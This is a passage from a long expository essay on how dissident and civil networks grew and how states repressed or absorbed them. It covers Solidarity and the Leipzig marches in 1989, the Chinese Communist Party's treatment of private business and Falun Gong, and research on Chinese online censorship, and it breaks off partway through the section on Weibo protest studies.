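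Although Jaruzelski could stop Solidarity from meeting, he was unable to repair the economy. By the late 1980s, Poland owed foreign lenders about $40 billion, and the government wanted people to accept higher prices. It asked for their approval in a November 1987 referendum but did not get enough votes. Two waves of strikes in 1988, led largely by younger workers, persuaded the interior minister to offer talks to Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa.

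The talks opened in February 1989 and produced a partly free election in June. Solidarity won all 161 lower-house seats it could contest and 99 of the 100 Senate seats, and by September one of its advisers headed the government. The union had no means of defeating the police, but it could offer cooperation that the government had failed to obtain by other means. English towns were in a similar position when kings needed a war tax and summoned them to Parliament.

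### Did surveillance make Poles protest?

Police watched Poles throughout this period, but it is hard to say whether this held Solidarity back. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2024) corrected their 2022 study of Upper Silesia, a mining and steel region where archives list the secret police officers in each of 297 municipalities. They had compared these lists with 276 Solidarity protests between 1980 and 1986. They measured sabotage by the value of the unpaid Saturday work that the state demanded between 1975 and 1979, assuming that people who produced little were shirking.

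Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 less sabotage. When Hager and Krakowski compared each municipality with itself over time, the figure for protest rose to 0.16. Police go where they expect trouble, so the researchers also looked for something that had brought officers to a town for reasons unrelated to expected trouble. They used the priests whom the police had recruited decades earlier, who helped the police recruit more informers. The Church assigned priests mainly to fill vacancies, so whether a parish got one whom the police could blackmail was partly luck.

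This method at first seemed to confirm both results. The researchers later found that they had included their control variables in only one of its two stages. Correcting the mistake reduces the estimated effect on protest from 0.154 to 0.038, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated reduction in sabotage grows from 0.128 to 0.171. Hager and Krakowski reply that the corrected test has few observations and is only one of several pieces of evidence.

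The rest of the evidence on protest is correlations and testimony. In 62 accounts by dissidents, anger was the emotion most closely associated with surveillance. Fear of informers also gave people a reason to prove themselves in public. When Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice in 1977, its members suspected him of working for the police and trusted him only after he took part in a hunger strike. These accounts make it plausible that surveillance provoked some people, but they come from people who became dissidents, and the people it frightened into silence left fewer memoirs.

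The result on sabotage is firmer, but Hager and Krakowski's explanation for it is doubtful. They think Solidarity restrained its members to deny the police an excuse for violence. However, their sabotage figures end in 1979, the year before Solidarity was founded. Fear could also explain the result, although they found the same pattern in places where officers had no instructions to look for sabotage.

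### The Stasi's informers

East Germany relied even more on surveillance. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that in the 1980s the Stasi, its Ministry for State Security, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers. Together they made up about one person in 75. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Stasi officers chose them and generally turned volunteers away.

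The Stasi preferred to stop opposition early and quietly. A student under suspicion might lose a university place, and a worker might lose a promotion. Officers also spread stories that were distorted but true enough to be believed, so that a suspect's friends would keep their distance. This targeted the trust that a new network most needs, because people who want to organize have to trust each other before they have much evidence that they should.

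To find out whether the damage lasted, Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of Stasi district borders. Most East German institutions took detailed orders from Berlin, but each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory. Neighbouring counties could therefore have very different numbers of informers for reasons that had little to do with the people who lived there. Active informers made up 0.38% of the population on average, with a range of 0.12% to 1.03%.

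The researchers followed East Germans who had lived in these counties before the Wall fell. An increase of one standard deviation in informer density (about 0.14 percentage points) lowered trust in strangers, measured in 2003 and 2008, by 0.1 of a standard deviation. It also reduced monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People from the more heavily watched counties also took less part in politics. Other differences between districts could have contributed, but the results held when the researchers controlled for local industry, pre-war voting and the strength of the 1953 uprising.

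The Polish study seems to point towards defiance and the East German study towards withdrawal, but they measure different things. The Polish study counts protests in the 1980s, while the East German study relies mainly on surveys taken after the regime had gone. Surveillance could easily make people angry with the government and wary of each other at the same time. Angry Poles also had a union to join, while East Germans had no comparable organization.

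In East Germany, the nearest equivalent was the Protestant churches. In 1978 their leaders reached an understanding with the party leader, Erich Honecker, that left them some freedom to run their own affairs. Small groups concerned with peace, the environment and human rights met on church premises and copied newsletters there. This partly suited the regime, because it kept critics indoors, where informers could sit among them. In June 1989 the Stasi counted about 160 such groups with some 2,500 members, or about one in every 6,500 East Germans.

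### Thirteen Mondays in Leipzig

A small congregation had met every Monday at St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig since the early 1980s to pray for peace. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, around 1,200 people gathered there on 4 September 1989 with banners calling for "An open country with free people". Hungary opened its border with Austria a week later, and thousands of East Germans left through it.

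From 25 September, people in Leipzig demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row, starting with a march of several thousand. On 9 October, when many expected the security forces to shoot, about 70,000 people marched and the police let them pass. Opp, Voss and Gern (1995), in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, stress that no group organized that gathering. Lohmann puts the peak at more than 300,000 on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall opened. Dale, in *Who were ‘the people’?*, quotes a protester who walked into the crowd alone and began to call out "We are the people!", quietly and then louder. The protester could see police but was not afraid.

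### How a population can change sides in weeks

Almost nobody expected the revolutions of 1989. As late as May 1988, US intelligence agencies rated the chance of a serious challenge to party rule in eastern Europe over the next five years as between remote and low. The economist Timur Kuran had published an explanation before the marches began. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. The Czech playwright Václav Havel had described the same behaviour in a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his window because he wants to be left alone. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people dislike falsifying their preferences and suffer psychologically when they do.

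In Kuran's model, each person weighs this cost against the rewards and punishments for taking a side. Let *x*, between 0 and 1, be how strongly someone privately prefers the opposition, and let *S* be the share of the population they expect to support it publicly. Supporting the opposition is worth *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*), and supporting the government is worth *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*). The functions *F* and *f* give the benefits of siding with many others, and *N* gives the satisfaction of being honest. In the simplest case, all three functions rise at the same constant rate and neither side has a built-in advantage. A person then joins the opposition once *S* reaches 1 − *x*.

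Suppose ten people have private preferences of 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first will protest alone. The next two will each join only if they see 20% of the group protesting, so the protest stays at 10%. Now suppose the police insult one of these two, raising that person's preference from 0.8 to 0.9. That person now needs to see only 10% protesting, and joins. With two people protesting, the third joins, then the fourth, and so on until all ten are protesting. The group's average private preference has risen from 0.54 to 0.55, while public opposition has risen from 10% to 100%.

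The last four people to join still privately prefer the old government but now hide that preference. Kuran thinks this is one reason revolutionary governments turn to repression so quickly, since their leaders have just seen how fast public support can vanish.

The model explains why a hated regime can look stable, but it is easy to fit to any revolution afterwards because nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand. Officials did know something about what people thought. The Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig ran anonymous polls, often with more than 1,000 respondents, which showed young people's attachment to the state falling sharply in the late 1980s. The government kept such results from the public, so citizens knew less than their rulers about how many others were discontented.

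Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) emphasizes what people learned from the marches about the regime itself. Each person knows only from private experience how bad the government is. A large turnout suggests that many others have had bad experiences too, which persuades more people to withdraw their support. The effect depends on how far turnout exceeds expectations and on who marches, because bystanders learn much more from a march of ordinary families than from one of known dissidents. Lohmann studied 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles up to 1991 and found that they faded as people had less to learn from them.

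Another explanation for the marches, from Opp, Voss and Gern, is that people overestimated their own influence. They based this on a survey of 1,300 Leipzigers in late 1990, in which many said they had thought their participation would make a difference. Lohmann objects that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, and that rational people might march without overestimating their influence. In her example, a revolt succeeds if at least three of ten people join. Success is worth 1 to each person, and each would suffer a private loss from joining that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

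Her example has three equilibria, in which each person joins with a probability of 0, about 3.6% or about 28%. The chance that at least three people join is 0, about 0.5% or about 57%, respectively. The same ten people, with the same grievances and as much to lose, may have almost no chance of overthrowing the government or a better than even chance, depending only on what they expect each other to do. Opp answered that the surveys are a better guide to the protesters' actual attitudes than a model with unrealistic assumptions. He may be right about the attitudes, but a survey taken after the protesters have won is poor evidence of what they believed beforehand.

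Informers are badly suited to stopping this kind of growth. They can betray a plan or make members of a group suspect each other, but most of the marchers in Leipzig had no plan and belonged to no group. They only needed to know that other people would be near a certain church on Monday evening, and the whole city knew that, including the Stasi. Surveillance had helped to prevent an East German equivalent of Solidarity, but stopping the crowds would have taken soldiers willing to shoot, like those the Chinese government had used in June.

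### Kotkin's objection

The historian Stephen Kotkin thinks dissidents get too much credit for the end of communist rule. In *Uncivil Society* (2009), written with a contribution by Jan Gross, he argues that outside Poland there was hardly any organized opposition. In his account, the communist establishment of officials, police and managers, which he calls "uncivil society", collapsed after borrowing from the West to buy consumer goods and then borrowing more to service the debt. Kotkin compares the collapse to a bank run, in which customers who have never met all try to withdraw their money at once.

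Research on East Germany gives him a good deal of support. In *East Germany 1989*, Dale reports that Opp and his colleagues found the civic groups were marginal and had very little success in getting others to protest. Dale's impression was that opposition members were considerably more likely to march than other people, but he accepts the survey evidence. He also quotes Jochen Läßig of New Forum, the best-known of the new groups, who found that many people wanted to sign up but very few would do any political work.

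Romania had even less organized opposition. Hall (2000), in *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution*, writes that street protests toppled several of the regimes that fell in 1989, and uses Romania to test theories of how crowds form. The Romanian unrest began in Timișoara, where parishioners gathered to stop the authorities from evicting a Hungarian pastor.

One reply to Kotkin is that even a bank run needs a time and a place. The prayer groups in Leipzig had spent years making Monday at St Nicholas' the obvious choice. Lohmann notes that Opp and his coauthors regard the setting as a perfect example of a focal point, where people can meet without arranging it. Small groups could also reach people far beyond their own members. On 9 October two activists from East Berlin filmed the march from a church tower and got the tape to West German television, which most East Germans could watch.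 The footage helped show the rest of the country that 70,000 people had marched and gone home safely, although the two activists had not brought out the crowd themselves.

Poland came first, so setting it aside as an exception is also misleading. By the time the Leipzig marches began, Poles had voted against their rulers and had a prime minister from Solidarity, and the Soviet Union had not sent in tanks. East Germans and Czechs could infer that it might not intervene in their countries either.

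The debts that Kotkin blames came partly from popular pressure. Edward Gierek became Poland's leader because the strikes of 1970 had brought down his predecessor, and he borrowed heavily to raise living standards and keep workers quiet. Workers without any lasting organization were therefore able to push the establishment towards bankruptcy. Kotkin is persuasive that there were few organized dissidents outside Poland, but less so if he means that the establishment failed on its own.

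### What the dissidents inherited

Much of what the movements used already existed. The churches in Poland and East Germany were far older than the regimes, and they survived because the parties had never fully absorbed them. The party-state itself had built the large shipyards and steelworks that brought thousands of workers together under one employer. Above all, the movements benefited from Soviet restraint. Moscow had sent troops against the East Germans in 1953, the Hungarians in 1956 and the Czechoslovaks in 1968, but in 1989 it did not. That decision came from inside the Soviet leadership, where Mann had thought struggles in such a system would end up.

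Poland contradicts the other half of his description. Solidarity's members fought the state from outside its chain of command for nine years, in workplaces the state owned. They also built links between workers and intellectuals, set up a press, developed a habit of disciplined strikes, and produced leaders with whom a frightened government could sign an agreement. Jaruzelski's regime might have decayed just as far without them, but it would have had nobody to negotiate with.

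Nearly all the regimes fell, whether their dissident networks were large or small, but the size of those networks affected who governed next. In Czechoslovakia, fewer than 2,000 people signed the human rights declaration Charter 77 in nearly thirteen years. Two days after police beat student marchers in November 1989, Havel and other signatories helped found Civic Forum, which negotiated the party's surrender, and Havel was president by the end of the year. In Romania, which had no such network, former communist officials around Ion Iliescu took power. East Germany's civic groups had helped start a revolution but had little organization outside their own circles. New Forum and its allies won 2.9% of the vote in the country's first free election in March 1990.

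## Private business and Falun Gong in China after 1978

The Chinese Communist Party also faced mass protests in 1989, and it stayed in power by sending in the army that June. Force alone doesn't explain how it has lasted since then, because much of China's economy has left state control. In those years, private business and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement built around meditation and slow exercises, both grew into large networks outside the Party's organization. The Party eventually invited business owners to join it, but it crushed Falun Gong in the summer of 1999.

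### Four revolutions at the margins

When Mao Zedong died in 1976, the state owned nearly all of China's industry and had organized farmers into communes. From 1979 his successors tried to revive the economy by letting state enterprises keep some of their profits. In *How China Became Capitalist*, a Cato Institute summary of their book, the economists Ronald Coase and Ning Wang argue that the most important changes of the 1980s came instead from four "marginal revolutions" among people at the edge of the socialist economy.

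The first was household farming. In 1978 eighteen farmers in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly agreed to divide the collective's land among their families. Each family would deliver its share of the state's grain quota and keep the rest of its harvest. Similar arrangements spread while the central government was still trying to strengthen the communes. In September 1980 the government allowed them where people had lost confidence in the collective, and by early 1982 it had made them national policy.

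Township and village enterprises were rural factories, mostly under local governments. They had no place in the state plan, so they bought raw materials on the black market and sent their own salesmen around the country. In 1987, when their output was growing by 20% a year, China's leader Deng Xiaoping said their success had come "out of the blue", according to FEE, an American free-market foundation.

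Private business returned to the cities because of unemployment. Mao's government had sent 20 million school-leavers to the countryside, partly because it could not find them jobs. After Mao died, they came back, found no work in the state sector, and in some places blocked the railways. The government then let people work for themselves. It called this the "individual economy", which RAND's *A Truly Great Leap Forward* (2013) describes as a euphemism for private business.

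Until 1988 an individual business could not legally employ more than seven people. Owners who wanted to expand often registered their firms as collectives and paid a township to use its name, a practice known as wearing a red hat. This made it easier to borrow from a bank and gave them some protection from the next campaign against capitalism. But the township could later claim that it owned the firm.

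The last of the four, the special economic zones, fits the theory least well. These were coastal enclaves, the first set up in 1980, where foreign companies could invest and firms could produce for world markets. Leaders in Guangdong province had asked for them, but Beijing approved and strictly controlled them. Coase and Wang themselves describe the zones as an attempt to use capitalism to save socialism.

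The Party could reach the people in most of these gaps. Each Chinese village had its own Party secretary, whereas an Assyrian king might not know what went on in a distant valley. Coase and Wang think Beijing was happy to leave the newcomers alone as long as they did not threaten state industry or the Party's hold on power. The gaps therefore depended on the rulers' tolerance, which they could withdraw.

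The private sector still grew very fast. Stempel's review of *Allies of the State* gives 90,000 private firms in 1989 and more than 1.5 million in 1999. Part of that increase must have come from existing firms giving up their "red hat" registration as collectives. The state's share of production, which is harder to distort in this way, fell from 77% in 1978 to 33% in 1996.

### Did officials steer it?

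The sociologist Victor Nee and the economist Sonja Opper also think that Chinese capitalism grew from below. For *Capitalism from Below* (2012), they studied more than 700 manufacturing firms in the Yangzi delta, the region around Shanghai, and found that private firms had grown despite government obstacles. Because the established economy shut them out, founders built their own networks of suppliers and distributors. But a survey of working firms leaves out those that officials closed or that never found a supplier, so it is better evidence of how firms got round the obstacles than of how often they succeeded.

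Other scholars give officials much more of the credit. Huang, in *The Theoretical and Practical Implications of China's Development Experience*, cites Andrew Walder and Yingyi Qian, who stress local governments' role through their township and village enterprises. Huang adds that since the mid-1990s growth has come mainly from local governments competing for outside investors, typically by offering them land below cost. The political scientist Bruce Dickson, in *Wealth into Power* (2008), goes further and calls the private sector a result of the state's initiatives. China had no capitalist class when the reforms began, and at least a quarter of its private firms had once been part of state enterprises.

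The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Coase and Wang accept that competition between regions drove growth after 1992. Nee and Opper, in *On Politicized Capitalism*, write that leaving state socialism also takes sustained state intervention to dismantle central planning and set rules for a market. Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether a county official who protected an illegal factory was acting for the state or against it, since he was disobeying Beijing with authority that Beijing had given him.

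Like the agents of Mann's ancient empires, many Chinese officials also served themselves, through relatives or partners in business. But their promotion depended on economic growth, so an official who helped private firms for his own benefit was usually also doing what his superiors wanted. The centre therefore seems to have kept a hold on its agents that the old empires had lacked.​

### How the Party took in the owners

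The Party banned the recruitment of entrepreneurs in 1989, but many local officials quietly recruited them anyway. In July 2001 the Party leader, Jiang Zemin, proposed admitting them openly, and in 2002 the Party changed its constitution to allow it. Holbig (2002) considered this a rational strategy for the Party, despite the serious ideological barriers to a working-class party admitting employers. According to Dickson, the Party wanted the cooperation of the firms that were creating most new jobs, and it wanted to keep their owners from becoming an organized opposition.

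Many of these owners were Party members rather than outsiders. Dickson surveyed about 600 owners of larger firms and 200 officials in eight counties, in 1997 and 1999 according to The Foreign Service Journal (2003). Carnegie Endowment's *Red Capitalists in China* (2003) reports that 40% of the owners belonged to the Party, compared with about 5% of the general population. Two-thirds of these "red capitalists" had joined before they went into business, and the Party recruited others afterward.

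The Party also set up branches inside private firms, where members meet, study policy and recruit colleagues. Fewer than 20% of the firms in Dickson's survey had one. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Communist Party's Private Sector Push* (2021) cites a national survey in which the share rose from 27% in 2002 to 48% in 2018. Large firms and firms whose owners belonged to the Party were more likely to have a branch. Many owners welcomed a branch as a sign of official approval and a way to reach policymakers, but family firms often feared losing control. According to Sixth Tone, which belongs to a state media group, the branches take no part in daily management.

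Chinascope's *Xinhua*, a translation of official figures for the end of 2024, lists 1.6 million Party organizations in enterprises of all kinds and describes coverage as essentially complete. But China had more than 55 million registered private firms by then, so even if all of these organizations were in private firms, there would be only about one for every 34. The Party requires a branch only where at least three members work, and small firms can share one, so "complete" probably means that most firms large enough to need a branch have one. The 48% figure must also come from a sample that over-represents larger firms.

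### What the owners wanted

Many Western scholars expected a richer China to become democratic. In the forecasts Dickson collects, Shaohua Hu expected democracy by 2011, Henry Rowen by 2015 and later by 2020, and Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel by about 2025. All of these dates have passed, and the Party still rules alone.

Private business owners showed little interest in replacing one-party rule. *Allies of the State* (Chen and Dickson, 2010) reports a survey, conducted in 2006 and 2007, of 2,071 owners in five coastal provinces that contained about 70% of China's private firms. Only 28% favoured competition between several parties, and 13% opposed one-party rule. About 80% wanted elections with more than one candidate under the existing party.

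These answers need some caution because the researchers ran the survey with the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, a business association that the Party leads. Owners who wanted the Party gone had good reason to hide it, as in Kuran's account of preference falsification, so the 28% is better read as a minimum.

Absorption doesn't seem to have made business owners loyal to the Party. Guiheux, in *Jie Chen and Bruce J. Dickson, Allies of the State* (2012), points out that belonging to the Party, an assembly or a business association did not determine an owner's political opinions. Owners with loans from state banks were less favourable to democracy, while those with the largest firms were more favourable. Owners' support for the regime depended mainly on their personal values and on whether they thought its policies were good. Membership may still have been useful to the Party,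 since it gave ambitious owners a way to pursue their interests without organizing separately.

### The action against technology companies

A few private companies later became large enough to worry the Party. Ant Group, a financial company founded by Jack Ma, ran a payment app with about a billion users and arranged loans for many of them. In October 2020 Ma gave a speech accusing regulators of stifling innovation. Within two weeks, and two days before trading was due to start, the authorities halted Ant's sale of shares, which would have been the largest to date.

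In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, the online retailer Ma co-founded, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. That July they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company listed its shares in New York. The same month, the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023. Some of these measures had ordinary justifications, and American and European regulators were also pursuing large technology companies. But few democratic governments could have stopped Ant so quickly, and none of the Chinese companies openly resisted.

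Private owners had some leverage, because each could invest less without consulting anyone. A nervous factory owner can postpone a new production line and blame the market. Private investment fell slightly in 2023, but a property slump was also depressing the economy, so it is uncertain how much of the decline the crackdown caused.

The Party then became more welcoming to private business. In February 2025 its leader, Xi Jinping, held a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs, including Ma. In April the legislature passed China's first law on promoting the private sector, which requires equal treatment for private firms and also affirms the Party's leadership. By then the state needed these firms for its technological plans as well as for jobs. Cheng (2025, *Private firms turn key to innovation, jobs*) reports that in 2024 private firms made up more than 90% of China's high-tech companies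 and handled 48.5% of the country's trade in high-tech products. The Party had become more dependent on private business without letting business owners organize as an independent political force.

### Falun Gong's growth in the 1990s

Falun Gong also began with official approval. It was one of many forms of qigong, a family of breathing and movement exercises that became very popular in the 1980s. Human Rights Watch's *Dangerous Meditation* quotes an official association's 1989 claim that one in twenty Chinese people practised qigong. Li Hongzhi began teaching his version, which added moral and spiritual doctrines, in the north-eastern city of Changchun in May 1992. The state-sponsored qigong society accepted it as a branch the following year.

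Tong's *An Organizational Analysis of the Falun Gong* (2002) describes how the movement spread. Li taught 56 training courses by September 1994, reaching somewhere between 20,000 and 200,000 people. After that, newcomers learned from books, videos and other practitioners, often at open-air sites in parks. Freedom House's *Falun Gong* lists doctors, farmers, soldiers and Party members among its practitioners. Much like early Christianity, Falun Gong crossed class lines and cost little to join.

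Falun Gong left the qigong society in 1996. Its leaders then applied to register with the commission for national minorities, the official Buddhist association and the Party's United Front Department, which deals with groups outside the Party. All three refused. In 1997 the leaders told the government that they would stop applying, and they declared their national organization dissolved.

Nobody knows how many people in China practised Falun Gong. The lowest official figure is about 2 million, while Falun Gong usually gives a figure of 70 to 80 million. In March 1999, four months before the ban, an official newspaper printed a figure of 40 million. Freedom House cites government sources and media reports for at least 70 million, and EBSCO, a reference publisher, says independent experts estimated tens of millions.

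The number of practice sites offers a rough check. The government counted 28,263, and Tong notes that Falun Gong did not dispute this. The average site would have had 74 people if there were 2.1 million practitioners, a believable number for a group exercising in a park, but almost 2,500 if there were 70 million. The higher figures are plausible only if most practitioners stayed at home or had tried the exercises and stopped. The lower ones may describe regular participants fairly well, although the government had a motive to understate the movement's size after banning it.

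### Ten thousand people outside the leaders' compound

On 25 April 1999 more than 10,000 Falun Gong practitioners lined two sides of Zhongnanhai, the Beijing compound where China's leaders live and work. Police had detained practitioners in nearby Tianjin during a protest over a critical article, and the crowd wanted them released and Falun Gong legally recognized. Human Rights Watch's *Defiance and Response* describes how organizers forbade banners, slogans, litter and conversations with journalists. The premier, Zhu Rongji, met the crowd's representatives, and the crowd went home that night.

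The government's first public response was mild. The Los Angeles Times' *Falun Gong May Exercise Rights* reported an official statement that the government had never banned qigong as exercise, along with a warning that surrounding the compound was wrong. In private, Jiang Zemin was alarmed. According to Tong's *Anatomy of Regime Repression in China* (2002), Jiang had hardly heard of Falun Gong before that day. That evening he wrote to his colleagues that this was the largest collective action since 1989, and he was bewildered by the movement's discipline and ability to mobilize people. Tong relies partly on a leaked insider history for these discussions, so their details are less certain than the public events.

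The leaders spent nearly three months preparing the campaign. More than 3,000 security agents reportedly investigated the movement at home and abroad. On 10 June the Party created the 610 Office, named after that date, to plan the campaign. A week later it put the office under a leading group headed by Li Lanqing, one of the Party's seven top leaders. The office and the group could both give orders across ministries, which ordinary law-enforcement committees found hard to do.

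Police began arresting organizers on 20 July, and the government announced the ban two days later. By its own estimate there were 2.3 million practitioners, too many to prosecute. At the rate courts had handled comparable crimes in 1998, trying them all would have taken more than 30 years. The Party therefore usually spared ordinary practitioners who renounced Falun Gong, much as the shoguns had spared Christians who obtained a temple certificate. Organizers who refused to renounce it faced dismissal or prison. By October, police had detained more than 20,000 people, less than 1% of the official estimate of practitioners.

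Group exercise in the parks stopped almost at once. Some practitioners went on protesting, but police usually removed them within minutes. Human rights organizations later documented torture and deaths in custody. The 610 Office lasted until 2018, when the Ministry of Public Security took over its work. The Party had destroyed Falun Gong as a public network inside China, but the movement survived abroad. Li had settled there before the ban, out of the Party's reach, and his followers built newspapers and a touring dance company.

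### When the Party absorbs and when it suppresses

A simple explanation for the different treatment of business and Falun Gong is that regimes absorb networks whose resources they need and suppress those that organize belief or loyalty independently. Business owners supplied jobs, taxes and technology, while Falun Gong supplied little the government needed, and its members looked to a teacher in New York for moral guidance. More than 300,000 Party members later renounced Falun Gong, so it had spread well inside the Party. The Party also had many capitalist members, but they did not share a leader outside it.

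*Graduated Controls* (Kang and Han, 2008) offers a way to test this on more than two cases. Kang and Han argue that the Chinese government treats organizations according to their capacity to challenge it and the public services they provide. They studied eight types of organization and found five levels of control.

| Organizations | Government's approach |
|---|---|
| Political opponents (their example is Falun Gong) | Ban them |
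| Trade unions and urban residents' committees | Create them and choose their leaders |
| Official Protestant churches | Bring them into a state system and approve their main decisions |
| Business associations and official charities | Encourage them, with some supervision |
| Small independent charities and hobby groups | Mostly leave them alone |

The churches don't fit the simple explanation, because they organize belief and the government absorbed them. Labour doesn't fit it either. The state needs workers at least as much as it needs investors, yet it runs the only legal trade unions and suppresses independent ones, which could become another Solidarity. The Party evidently won't bargain with whoever organizes a resource just because it needs that resource.

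Tong suggests that Falun Gong's mistake was to protest at the Party's headquarters. The Party had tolerated unregistered groups that demonstrated against local offices, but it would not tolerate a crowd there. That probably explains the timing of the ban, but not why the Party also banned Zhong Gong, another large qigong movement, in the same year. Zhong Gong had staged nothing like the April gathering, and having a wealthy businessman as its founder did not protect it.

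A better rule is that the Party suppresses networks that can bring people together across many places under leaders it does not control. When it needs a network's resources, it usually keeps the useful activity going under its own supervision, as it did with churches, unions and technology companies. The Party had no such use for Falun Gong's practice sites once it decided that people could exercise without them.

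The weakness of this rule is that a group's capacity is much easier to see after a confrontation. Officials treated Falun Gong as harmless until April 1999, and Kang and Han classified it as a political opponent years after the ban. *State–society relations under a new model of control in China* (2020) argues that models of this kind explain less than they used to, because some grassroots groups now help make policy although the models predict tighter control.

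The fate of business owners' clubs fits the rule better, because the Party needed the members but not the network. In 2021 the Taishan Club, a private association of some of China's richest entrepreneurs, disbanded. The same year Hupan University, a business academy that Ma had helped to found, stopped admitting students under official pressure and dropped "university" from its name. Its students were company founders from across the country, and most of them kept running their companies.

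## Protest, censorship and early AI surveillance online, 2000 to 2022

Chinese officials could pressure the Taishan Club and Hupan University because both had known members and leaders. Around 2000, many people in the West expected the internet to produce groups with neither, which no government could control. The Arab uprisings of 2011 seemed to prove them right. Over the next decade, many researchers became much less hopeful, largely because of what they learned about China.

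### The belief in liberation technology

In March 2000 the US president, Bill Clinton, compared China's attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to the wall. In his 2010 article "Liberation Technology", the political scientist Larry Diamond gave a name to the wider belief that the internet could help free people from state control, but he also warned that governments were learning to filter and watch the same networks.

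The reasoning resembled Mann's account of outflanking. KOR had needed paper, printers and couriers to get *Robotnik* from one Polish factory town to another, and the police could target any of them. A person with an internet connection could reach thousands of strangers at almost no cost, from another country if necessary.

In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. His neighbours protested, and videos of the protests spread on Facebook and on the satellite channel Al Jazeera. Tunisia's president fled four weeks later. In Egypt, a Facebook page in memory of Khaled Said, a young man whom police had beaten to death, helped call the protests of 25 January 2011. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

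Egypt is weaker evidence for the belief than it first appeared. Mubarak's government cut off nearly all internet access for about five days from the night of 27 January, and the crowds grew during the shutdown. In both countries, the army also declined to save the president. Syrians and Bahrainis used Facebook too, but their rulers were willing to shoot protesters and had foreign help.

The internet had made it much easier to gather a crowd in Egypt, but it had not organized the protesters into a party, and they did not go on to govern. The Muslim Brotherhood, founded in 1928, won the first elections after the uprising, and the army removed it in 2013. East Germany's New Forum had also helped start a revolution and then lost to better-organized parties.

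Scholars changed their minds over the following decade. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) write in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* that the early hopes were soon dashed. Feldstein, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, describes a new wave of repression that relies on targeted surveillance, website blocking and disinformation.

### What Chinese censors removed

In February 2011, anonymous posts called for a "Jasmine Revolution" in Chinese cities. Few people came, and police detained dozens of activists and lawyers that spring, including the artist Ai Weiwei. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) used posts from the same months to work out what the censors were trying to prevent.

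The researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, then checked repeatedly to see which had been deleted. It could save posts before censors deleted them because the censors, who might number up to 1,000 at a single site, mostly read posts by hand. They made most of their deletions within 24 hours. The researchers chose 85 topics, ranging from dissidents to an online game, and analysed 127,283 posts. Censors had removed about 13% of all posts.

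The researchers then found 87 bursts, or sudden increases in discussion of a topic, and identified the event behind each one. An event had "collective action potential" if it involved an offline protest or crowd, people who had organized such gatherings before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests. During bursts about events with this potential, the share of posts that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. It was 1 point lower during bursts about government policy and 4 points lower during bursts about other news.

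Criticism of the government made no measurable difference to whether Chinese censors removed a post. In three cases with potential for collective action, including Ai Weiwei's arrest, they removed about 80% of both critical and supportive posts. On three sensitive policy topics, including the one-child policy, they removed about 10% of both. They left up a blogger's complaint that the Communist Party had never honoured its promise of democracy, but deleted a post that condemned a man who had bombed government buildings in Fuzhou and praised the government's housing measures. They also deleted posts about a rush to buy salt, which people wrongly thought would protect them from Japanese nuclear fallout.

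Studies that collect other people's posts miss anything a site blocks before it appears, so King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, wrote their own posts. Assistants opened 200 accounts at 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts, with types of post randomly assigned to accounts. To learn how censorship worked from the inside, the researchers also set up a social media site in China with help from Chinese firms they hired. According to King's summary in *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship*, sites routinely published criticism of leaders and policies, but posts with collective action potential were much more likely to be censored, whichever side they took.

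This amounts to a policy against the growth of networks. People who are unhappy with a corrupt mayor, including those who hide their views in public (preference falsification), can learn from a post about a crowd outside the mayor's office that others have already acted. A complaint about the mayor shows them only that one other person is unhappy. King and colleagues cite Kuran and Lohmann on this point, and describe the censors' aim as "clipping social ties". The government can also use complaints to learn which mayors are corrupt.

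The central government supported Chen Fei, an environmental activist in Wenzhou, but he had founded an organization with more than 400 members, and censors removed every post supporting him on a local website. A similar rule best explains the Party's treatment of churches, unions and Falun Gong, except that here the censors acted against a network that was still local and friendly.

The two studies infer the government's aims from what its censors delete, which leaves out its other methods. Police can arrest a critic whose post is still online, and people who expect to be arrested may never post their criticism. King and colleagues acknowledge that fear and self-censorship are probably the most important things their method misses. They also found in 2013 that no automatic system could match human readers' accuracy, though language models now can.

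### Protests that spread anyway

The 2013 study left out Weibo, a service similar to Twitter that opened in August 2009 and had over 500 million registered users by the end of 2012. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) used 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 to test whether the service helped protests spread from city to city. They took their protest records from Radio Free Asia and most of their strike records from China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong organization.

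To measure how closely two cities were connected, the researchers counted how often Weibo users in one city reposted messages from the other, excluding posts about protests and strikes. They then checked whether a protest in one city made protests more likely over the next two days in the cities most connected to it. Such cities might have protested together anyway, for example because they had the same industries, so the researchers measured how much protests in those cities had tended to occur together before Weibo existed and subtracted this from the later figure.

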